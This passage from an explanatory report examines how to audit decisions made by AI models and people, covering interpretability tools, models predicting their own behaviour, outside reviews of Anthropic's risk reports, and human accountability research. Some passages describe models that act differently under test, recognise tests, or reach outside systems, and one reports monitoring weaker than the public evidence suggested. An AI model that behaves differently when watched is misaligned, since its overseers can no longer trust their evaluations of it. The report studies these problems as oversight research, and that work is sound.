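Each thorough investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model, and a lighter version cost about $0.90. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under investigation. Karvonen and colleagues also got successful investigations from another investigating model for less than a tenth of the price of Claude. At these prices, a bank could afford to investigate every complaint about its model.

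The method is built for large effects. When the researchers turned their results into test questions, they counted an edit as a cause if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points or less. The 3.2-point gap in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study would count as no effect. An auditor looking for discrimination would need far more than 30 responses per version, or many different files.

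Some behaviour also has no cause that would be useful to report. In some stories, trivially rewording the prompt changed the main character's name from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filtered such cases out of their test questions because they did not expect anyone to be able to predict them. An applicant refused because of a similarly trivial difference could get a truthful explanation, but it would not help them plan a second application.

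### Reading a model's internals

An auditor with enough access can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading them. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations in ordinary language, a natural-language autoencoder writes a description of them, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features.

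To test whether the tools explain behaviour, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a claim that some edit would change what the model did. Claude estimated the probability that the claim was true, sometimes from the conversation alone and sometimes with up to five uses of a tool. It judged 1,294 claims about Gemma.

None of the tools improved the estimates, which the researchers scored by how reliably they ranked true claims above false ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Across various settings, the tools changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings, without any gain.

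The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only 0.6% of the true claims in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions were about one causing the other. The same kinds of tool have worked well on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret. In those models, the activations may contain a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, and an auditor can spot it. In a refused loan application, the income, debts and address are already in the file, and the auditor wants to know which of them mattered.

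This result does not rule out other ways of inspecting a model's internals. The predictor was allowed to read the activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict. Tools that trace a model's calculations step by step, like those Anthropic used on 36 + 59, might reveal causes that these three miss.

An auditor who can edit the prompt and run it again doesn't need these tools. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to know whether to trust the tools on questions that editing a prompt can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Anthropic has used such tools for questions like this, and the new results give auditors less reason to rely on the answers.

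### Can training make a model a better witness?

The investigations also produced thousands of edits with known effects, which the researchers used to train models to predict their own behaviour. They showed a model one of its own conversations, described an edit to it, and asked whether the edit would have changed the response. The answers were much better after training. The improvement carried over to conversations from a different source and to exam questions with planted hints, even though the training had included no hints.

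But the trained models only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outsider given the same conversations. The researchers also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Unlike the people in the homes and films studies, the models showed no sign of having information about themselves that an outsider could not learn.

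Training models to explain themselves in their own words had mixed results. When the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 reported whether a hint had caused its answer, training raised its accuracy from 59% to 68%, compared with 64% for Claude. The 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On ordinary conversations, the trained explanations helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they confidently described specific edits that often would not have had the stated effect. An auditor who can run the model should therefore treat its explanations as suggestions to test.

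### Gaps in a model audit

An auditor who can run a model as often as necessary still learns only about the cases they try. If 3,000 test applications produce no discriminatory refusals, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a bank that makes 100,000 decisions would make about 100 discriminatory refusals. The rate could be even higher if the test applications don't resemble the real ones.

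The model may also change after the audit. A bank that rents a model from a developer may get a new version without asking for one. The copies of Qwen that Atkinson and colleagues saved during training show that an audit of one version is weak evidence about the next. An auditor with the model's files can record a digital fingerprint of them and later check that the bank is still using the same model. People change too, but a bank does not replace a loan officer overnight with someone else under the same name.

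Models may behave differently under test, too. Slack and colleagues built models designed to do this, but a model can also detect signs of a test without anyone having designed it to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also warns that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow, and that some harmful behaviour may arise only in circumstances that are hard to find.

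Records help with these problems if the auditor can be sure they are complete. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for signs that the models had reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records, which staff found later while gathering files for METR.

### What METR could confirm about Anthropic

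METR's work on Anthropic's models shows how much an audit depends on the auditor's access. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, mainly by sending it tasks over the internet as a customer would. The model solved some software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities because it did not have enough hard tasks. Tests like these can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one.

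In May, METR also reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report, including METR's own tests. It found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

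The August *Risk Report* contained a longer argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report's internal version, so they could check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic had left anything out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

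The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe had indeed been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

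An auditor might similarly conclude that a new bank clerk poses little danger because the clerk has no key to the vault. That conclusion is sound, but it isn't evidence that the clerk is honest, and it stops being true when the clerk gets a key. Models gain abilities quickly, and the report's evidence was already three months old when the review came out.

Five days before that review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does, but says it cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The first results appeared in November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the *Risk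 Report* and other unpublished data. The review again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers cannot fully check that work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. But the company under examination decides what the public may see, whereas under the CJEU's rule on trade secrets a regulator or court decides what the affected person may see.

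Ajeya Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation of an incident at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Cotra also thinks that talk of auditing is premature, because developers' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A bank's auditor, by contrast, can check decisions against a lending policy and a discrimination statute.

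### A proof checked before anyone understood it

An audit can fully succeed without anyone understanding the thing audited, if the standard is exact enough. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

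*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how the proof was certified the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem it proved was identical to Mathlib's statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof, working from a plain export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

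Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran further checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. People have been slower to understand the proof than to check it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the argument, but it relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. A team at Anthropic has since cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version also passed every check.

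So a result can be audited without anyone understanding how the decider reached it. The computers could check this proof even if Claude couldn't explain its methods or its written reasoning was unfaithful. But people did have to understand the question, because if Mathlib's statement had been subtly wrong, the computers would have certified a proof of something else.

### Why most decisions have no such checker

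The hospital program would have come close to passing a formal requirement that it predict patients' costs equally well for both races, but the sickest Black patients would still have missed out on care. Its makers had chosen the wrong thing for it to predict. The researchers discovered this by comparing its scores with something such a requirement would not have mentioned.

For most decisions, nobody can write down a complete requirement. Whether Site B is the better place for a clinic depends on what "better" means, which members of the health board may disagree about, and on facts outside any file, such as whether the buses will still run in five years. Unlike a proof, which contains everything needed to check it and stays valid, a lending rule that was fair and accurate last year can become unfair and inaccurate after a factory closes.

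Parts of a decision can still have an exact standard. For example, a bank might require that an applicant's postcode never change the outcome. A computer could check the bank's points-based model against this rule for every possible combination of income, repayments and postcode, and the model would quickly fail because of its postcode penalty. If the bank instead used a language model to read applicants' letters, an auditor would have to rely on samples, because nobody could list every possible letter.

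Similarly, a program can recompute the health board's totals for the two sites. If the board sets the weight on access at 0.5 itself, an auditor can also test whether the model's choices fit that weight. But no program can prove that 0.5 is the right weight, because that depends on how much the board thinks shorter journeys are worth to its patients.

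## Do stated reasons lead to better decisions?

A council could make the health board explain at a public meeting why it gives access a weight of 0.5. Board members might then think harder about the weight, or they might choose whichever weight would draw the fewest complaints. People who argue for transparency usually assume the members would think harder. But some people would want the board to give its reasons even if doing so made no difference to the decision.

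### A means or an end?

If two benefits offices decided every claim identically, mistakes included, but only one told claimants the reason, most people would rather deal with that one. This is partly because a claimant who knows the reason can correct an error or drop a hopeless appeal. Anyone who would still prefer that office even if no claimant ever appealed or used the reasons thinks that transparency is part of what makes an official decision good. They might argue that an office with power over people owes those people an account of how it uses that power. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights comes close to this view, because it makes the duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration.

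On the other view, reasons matter only for their effects. Most patients would prefer a surgeon who loses 2% of patients and cannot explain her technique to one who loses 4% and explains it well. The six elements of decision quality fit this view, since none of them requires the decision-maker to share reasons with anyone.

The first view is most convincing where one party has authority over another, as in decisions about benefits or bail. It is much weaker for a diagnosis, where doctor and patient want the same thing. But even someone who thinks an office owes claimants its reasons has to decide how many extra wrong refusals to accept in exchange for them, and that depends on how giving reasons affects accuracy.

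### Expecting to answer for a judgement

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that the effects of accountability depend on timing and audience. People think most self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose views they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a good reason to ask, and cares more about how the judgement was reached than about hearing a particular answer.

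An earlier experiment shows why timing and audience matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty. Some expected their answers to stay confidential, while others expected to justify their views in a recorded conversation with a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and half afterwards. Raters scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity, meaning how far each person recognised and connected different sides of the question.

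| Expected to answer to | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first (7 = most liberal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before marking a position, those who had to answer to a listener whose views they didn't know had clearly more complex thoughts than those who answered to nobody. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their own position towards the listener's. Among people who had already marked a position, accountability made their thoughts simpler, apparently because they were busy defending themselves.

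These effects have limits, since even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 on a scale where someone "of two minds" about executions scored 3. The scale also measures how complex people's reasoning is, not how accurate, and the death penalty has no agreed right answer to check their views against. Still, a loan officer who refuses an application and then writes up the reasons resembles the people who committed themselves first, and usually also knows what the manager wants to hear. A bank that wanted the paperwork to improve its lending would ask officers to write down the points on both sides before they decide.

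*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountable managers sometimes stressed information that the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

 

Hall (2015) cites studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance reviews, but *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments and reports many desirable effects. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the 1989 experiment and the 1999 review, told the journalist Julie Beck that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". Both conclusions may be right, because laboratory studies often hide the audience's preferences and few employers hide theirs.

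### Process or outcome?

People can be accountable for how they make a decision (process accountability) or for its outcome. Most researchers have favoured process accountability because they worried that people who are accountable for outcomes grow anxious and keep spending money on failing projects.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, 2017) point out that most of this evidence came from single laboratory sessions. They ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They randomly assigned each forecaster to be judged on accuracy, process or both. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as making more forecasts per question and linking to sources. The other half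 came from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 if it happens. The average forecasts of the people judged on outcome scored 0.28, against 0.33 for those judged on process and 0.30 for those judged on both. The gap between the outcome and process groups grew over time, and is about the same as the gap between always giving the right answer a 63% chance and always giving it 59%.

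A group that was not held accountable scored 0.41, though the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. The process group's written reasons, however, did more to improve the forecasts of people who read them. Requiring someone to explain a decision may therefore help their colleagues more than it helps the person deciding.

Part of the outcome group's lead may have come from more frequent feedback, since its members received accuracy scores about three times a month while the process group received process scores monthly. Chang and colleagues also accept that a different set of process rules might have done better. Their questions had answers within months, so the result may apply to bank loans but not to decisions with much slower outcomes, such as those about a nuclear waste site.

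Having to explain a judgment sometimes has little effect on its accuracy. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen taught people to estimate how toxic invented bugs were from features such as leg length. At random moments, some had to explain an estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. On a 50-point scale, their average error in the final test was 6.2, compared with 5.5 for people who explained nothing. In a second experiment with a simpler rule for toxicity, the figures were 6.2 and 5.8. Neither difference was good evidence that explaining affected accuracy, but people were less confident in the estimates they had to explain.

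### Jam, courses and posters

Analysing one's reasons can also make a preference worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated choice. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' rankings was 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had.

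In the second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. The second group's result should concern decision analysts, because building an additive value model begins with the same exercise. Wilson and Schooler suggest that rating everything made the courses seem more alike. An analyst could answer that the ratings are only useful once someone has weighted and added them.

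Expert opinion is an odd standard for a preference, since a student who enjoys a jam that experts dislike has made no mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) instead measured students' satisfaction with their choices. Students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it some weeks later than students who chose without doing so.

Newell and Shanks doubt the wider lesson people have drawn from the jam study. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their later book, they note that most participants tasted all five jams before giving reasons for any of their reactions, so they may have mixed up the tastes. Five people in an early version gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts, though five is too few to support a firm conclusion.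 The students' reasons also closely matched their own ratings, so they seem to have known what their ratings were based on.

Other researchers went further than Wilson and Schooler and claimed that people choose best when they don't consciously think about the choice. In one experiment with imaginary cars, 60% of people chose the best car after solving anagrams for a few minutes, compared with 25% of those who spent that time thinking about the cars. Many laboratories could not repeat this result. In a study of almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether they had deliberated, been distracted or answered at once.

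The narrower finding about reasons has held up better than the claim about unconscious thought. It seems most likely to apply where people lack words for what matters to them, as most people do when judging jam. A loan officer has words for income and debt, but an interviewer who has to explain a good impression of a candidate may cite whatever is easiest to write down and then give it too much weight.

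### Do explanations help people catch a model's mistakes?

When a person makes the final decision with a model's advice, the reasons come from the model, and their main practical use is to help the person spot bad advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) tested this in experiments where 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone received the same predictions, but the model appeared to use either a few features or many, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

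People who could see a model's short formula were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh attributes the missed mistakes to information overload. Someone busy checking how the formula uses the number of bathrooms may not notice that three is unusual for a one-bedroom flat.

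Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from a model about as accurate as they were, so that the two might catch each other's errors. On three sets of tasks, people with the model did better than either alone, but explanations of the model's advice did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

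Those effects can cancel out. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, a reviewer accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones, and so gets 72 + 10 = 82 cases right. With explanations, the reviewer trusts the model more, accepting 95% of its right answers but rejecting only 30% of its wrong ones, and still gets 76 + 6 = 82 cases right.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decisions rather than creative work, and in tasks where the AI was more accurate than the person. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

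Experiments with language models have found much the same. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 308 people and found that explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

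Seeing how a model works can also reduce trust in it, and not always for good reasons. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a program that scored how positive a piece of writing was and could highlight the words behind the score. Highlighting reassured users whose score had surprised them, but users who had thought the program was working well focused on individual words it had misjudged and lost confidence in it.

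### What a refused borrower learns

Explanations also go to the people a decision affects, who need to know what to do next. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, John-Mathews (2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. A quarter received no explanation, and a quarter saw a readable points system like the bank's. The others were told about a neural network and given either Shapley values for each factor or counterfactuals showing what loan size and length would have been approved. The points system and the neural network were about equally accurate.

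| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to change the application and get the loan (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Right answers on how to do so (out of 2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Right answers on how other changes would affect the result (out of 2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People who saw Shapley values felt more able to fix their application but were hardly any better at it. Counterfactuals, the kind of explanation the CJEU has said may be enough, helped people with the two factors mentioned but left them worse at predicting the effect of anything else. The points system did best on both tests.

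The results come from one imaginary case, with only two questions for each test. One correct answer was that the applicant had to ask for more money, €3,500, to improve the chance of approval. Few people would guess that, which partly accounts for the low score when no explanation was given.

Readable models can also lead people to conclusions the models don't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models and asked what could and could not be concluded from them. People most often read too much into the explanations they understood most easily. Those who read too much into the explanations were more confident than those who recognised the limits.

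### Accuracy against explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors rely on trials even when they can't explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without fully understanding why it helps. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation can turn out to be useless or harmful. London therefore wants developers to show that a system is accurate and reliable for a specific use, and thinks insisting on explanations could lead to deaths if it means using a less accurate system.

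The main reply is that explanations let people find errors that accuracy figures miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to send such patients home could have killed some of them. The team could delete the rule from the readable model but could not tell what else the neural network had learned, so they decided against using the network on patients.

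A test on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, since asthma patients did well in those too. A trial of the system in use might have exposed it, though at some risk to the patients. London's position is strongest where researchers can run such trials safely, as they do with drugs, and where the system does the same job after the trial as during it.

### How much must review correct?

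Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque model that errs in 8% of cases and a readable one that errs in 10%. Doctors review every decision. If e is a model's error rate and r is the share of its errors that review corrects, the error rate after review is

e (1 − r)

If doctors correct a tenth of the opaque model's errors, its error rate falls from 8% to 7.2%. The readable model starts at 10%, so it does better only if doctors correct more than 28% of its errors. Being able to read the model would have to nearly triple the share of errors that doctors catch.

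The requirement depends heavily on the gap in accuracy.

| Readable model's error rate | Share of its errors that review must correct |
|---|---|
| 8% | More than 10% |
| 9% | More than 20% |
| 10% | More than 28% |
| 12% | More than 40% |

If Rudin is right that readable models usually lose little accuracy on data in tables, the first two rows are the relevant ones for a bank. Readable models may lose much more accuracy on scans or doctors' letters.

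The calculation assumes that both models face the same cases, that all errors are equally bad, and that review costs the same for each model and introduces no new errors. The last assumption is doubtful, given how often people in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments made a better model's decisions worse. Suppose doctors who can read the model feel freer to overrule it and wrongly reverse 1% of its correct decisions, while those with the opaque model reverse none. That adds 0.9 percentage points of error, and review must then correct more than 37% of the readable model's mistakes. The assumption that all errors are equally bad is also doubtful, because sending home a patient who then dies is far worse than keeping a healthy one in overnight.

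None of the user studies above suggests that explanations triple the share of errors people catch, and in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's experiments, people were worse at catching large errors when they could see the model's formula. On this evidence, the readable model would probably be the worse choice if its only advantage came from doctors checking individual cases.

The pneumonia team used its readable model differently, to find a bad rule that it could then remove for every future patient. If such a rule accounted for 3 percentage points of the readable model's 10% error rate, deleting it would lower the rate to 7%, below the opaque model's 7.2%, before any doctor reviewed a case. People can sometimes repair an opaque model too, as Obermeyer and colleagues showed with the hospital risk score, but they needed unusual access to data and already suspected what was wrong.

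A hospital could measure the share of errors its doctors would catch. It could plant known mistakes in a few hundred old files, give each model to half of the doctors, and count how many mistakes they correct and how many good decisions they spoil.

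## Should a model have to be more transparent than a person?

A hospital may require a model's reasoning to be readable, yet let its doctors decide the same cases by judgement that nobody can inspect. Zerilli and colleagues object to this inconsistency in a 2019 paper, the best-known statement of the double standard argument, which says that models should not have to be more transparent than the people they replace.

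Some proposals would hold AI systems to a standard of transparency that nobody applies to judges, doctors or bankers. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. In areas such as law, medicine and finance, it wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems even if these were less accurate.

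### The argument

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out so that each part can be attacked separately:

1. Opaque models are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, people who want opaque models to be more transparent are mistaken.
3. Therefore, those people are mistaken.

Zerilli and colleagues illustrate how opaque people are by pointing out that they often mistake their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. They cite research on unconscious prejudice and common errors of judgement, and give examples from the courts. A judge who has settled on a fair result may then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, because only the trial judge saw the witness testify. A sentencing judge may say how much weight each factor received,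 but not what led to those weights.

Zerilli and colleagues also argue that most people don't need to know the internal workings behind a decision. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. That explains her decision well, and describing billions of neurons would not improve the explanation. Zerilli and colleagues think officials' decisions have the same form, so a good explanation of one cites beliefs and aims, as Dennett's intentional stance does. They want explanations of models to work at a similar level. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that frequent night trips raised the predicted risk of an accident, and that doing 10% or less of their driving at night would have earned the cheapest rate.

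Their position is more moderate than Hill's summary suggests. They support a legal right to an explanation and dispute only its form. They want the standard to depend on the stakes, with regular reviews of performance for parole decisions and perhaps only a certificate of competence for a program that recommends films. They also concede that a stricter standard for models would probably be justified if models became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

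The weak point in their proposal is the source of the explanations. Mary can at least try to report her own reasons, but the insurer would have to get its explanation from a surrogate model or by changing the driver's details and running the model again. Krishna and colleagues later found that such methods often give conflicting explanations, so an explanation at the right level for the driver can still be wrong about the model.

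### Reasons as promises

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the claim that models are at least as transparent as people. Psychological studies show that people are often wrong about their reasons, but the claim holds only if people are never more transparent than models. Peters thinks they sometimes are, because giving a reason is partly a promise. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has told her colleagues how she will treat the next candidate. She knows they will call her inconsistent if she then hires someone with no experience, so she tends to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave, even if it was not her actual reason the first time.

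Later versions of the experiment in which researchers secretly swapped photographs provide some evidence for this. When participants chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. Strandberg and colleagues did something similar with political opinions, telling people they had given the opposite of their real answer. Many accepted the false answer and still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

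Peters contrasts this with an explanation tool such as LIME, which describes a model but cannot change it. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the tool identifies age as the basis for the prediction because age is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer corrects it. A parole officer who gave the same false explanation might start considering age.

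This would do little for the prisoner whose case came first, since a promise about future cases doesn't explain an earlier decision. The officer might also keep using ethnicity while considering age. In the experiments, people committed to opinions they had never held, so a mistaken reason can carry over into later decisions.

Peters also argues that people probably follow the reasons they give fairly well, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But a colleague can notice an inconsistency only by seeing several similar decisions together. The insurance executives in Kahneman's noise audit greatly underestimated how much their underwriters disagreed. The family doctors in Harries's research presumably explained prescriptions to patients every working day, yet the weights they said they gave to different factors matched their decisions only moderately well.

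### Can a language model keep its word?

A language model that explains its own choice differs from the tools Peters discusses because its explanation stays in the input for the rest of the conversation and can affect what it does next. If the health board's model writes that access matters most and the board then asks about a third site, the model will process that statement before choosing and may well choose consistently with it, as a person would.

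A model that states a principle in one conversation starts the next without it unless somebody copies it across. Plunkett and colleagues asked models in one conversation how much weight they gave each factor and asked for their choices in others, so the reported weights could not influence the choices. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 abandoned its stated principle about self-driving cars when only the sexes of the victims had changed. A person who did that in front of colleagues would be expected to explain why.

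Training could change a model's behaviour to fit the reasons it has given, but most of the training for faithfulness described so far has a different aim. Hase and Potts, for example, rewarded a model for reasoning that helped a reader predict its answers, which mainly changes the explanation to fit the behaviour.

A bank can itself promise publicly that postcodes do not count in its lending decisions, remove them from the model's input, and let an auditor check whether other details act as proxies for them. This promise may be easier to check than a loan officer's. Peters's objection therefore holds against a company that passes on its model's explanations without adopting them as policy, but is much weaker against one that commits to the stated reasons and tests whether its model's decisions are consistent with them.

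Peters also argues that an expert's hunch may be a forgotten rule, such as one a doctor learned at medical school and applied deliberately for years. The hunch is opaque, but it began as a reason that other doctors had examined. Peters accepts that people can absorb prejudices in the same way. A patient who hears "I just had a feeling" cannot tell whether the hunch came from an examined rule or a prejudice.

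### The institutions around a decision

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure thinks that comparing one mind with one model leaves out most of what makes human decisions trustworthy. As Peters summarises the objection, judges and officials work within legal norms and social checks that can make up for the limits of individual minds. *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* notes, for example, that clients often follow a solicitor's recommendation without a full account of the reasons, but that the solicitor has professional duties and must be ready to justify the advice.

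Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, argues that people can sometimes discover the reason for a decision without the decider's help. A doctor may be unable to say why she admitted one patient and sent another home, but someone who knows her training and the habits of her ward may be able to work it out. Adams sees no reason to prefer the decider's own explanation over one that somebody else finds.

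Knowing how an institution works can also help to explain a model. The pneumonia model's rule about asthma made sense once people considered how hospitals treated patients with asthma, but they had to see the rule before they could look for its origin. An investigator can often predict a doctor's rule from the norms of the profession.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that institutions provide less of a check than people suppose. The right to appeal is often narrow, and research suggests that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and juries similarly. Committee members have to justify their views, but other members may accept poor justifications. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone jump the queue for a photocopier if the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason for jumping the queue. Zerilli and colleagues acknowledge that a queue differs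 from a public committee.

Organisations can also build checks around a model. A bank can name the person who approved it, keep a log of its decisions and let a human hear appeals. However, many existing checks are designed for human failings. A tribunal can ask whether an officer read the file or had a personal interest in the result, but neither question would have exposed the hospital program that used cost as a measure of sickness. Maclure's objection therefore supports requiring more transparency from a model than from a person until the model's owner has checks suited to the mistakes models make.

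### Why people seem easier to understand

People may also demand less transparency of human decision-makers because they wrongly think they understand them. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent and received a six-year sentence, based partly on an algorithm's estimate of his risk of reoffending. He appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had calculated his risk. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) points out that judges assess defendants every day without explaining how.

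Three experiments tested the idea with about 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a parole decision, a recorded job interview or a scan for arthritis. Some read that a person made the assessment and others that an algorithm did. They then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how well they understood the process. Half of them first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know.

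| Who made the assessment | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
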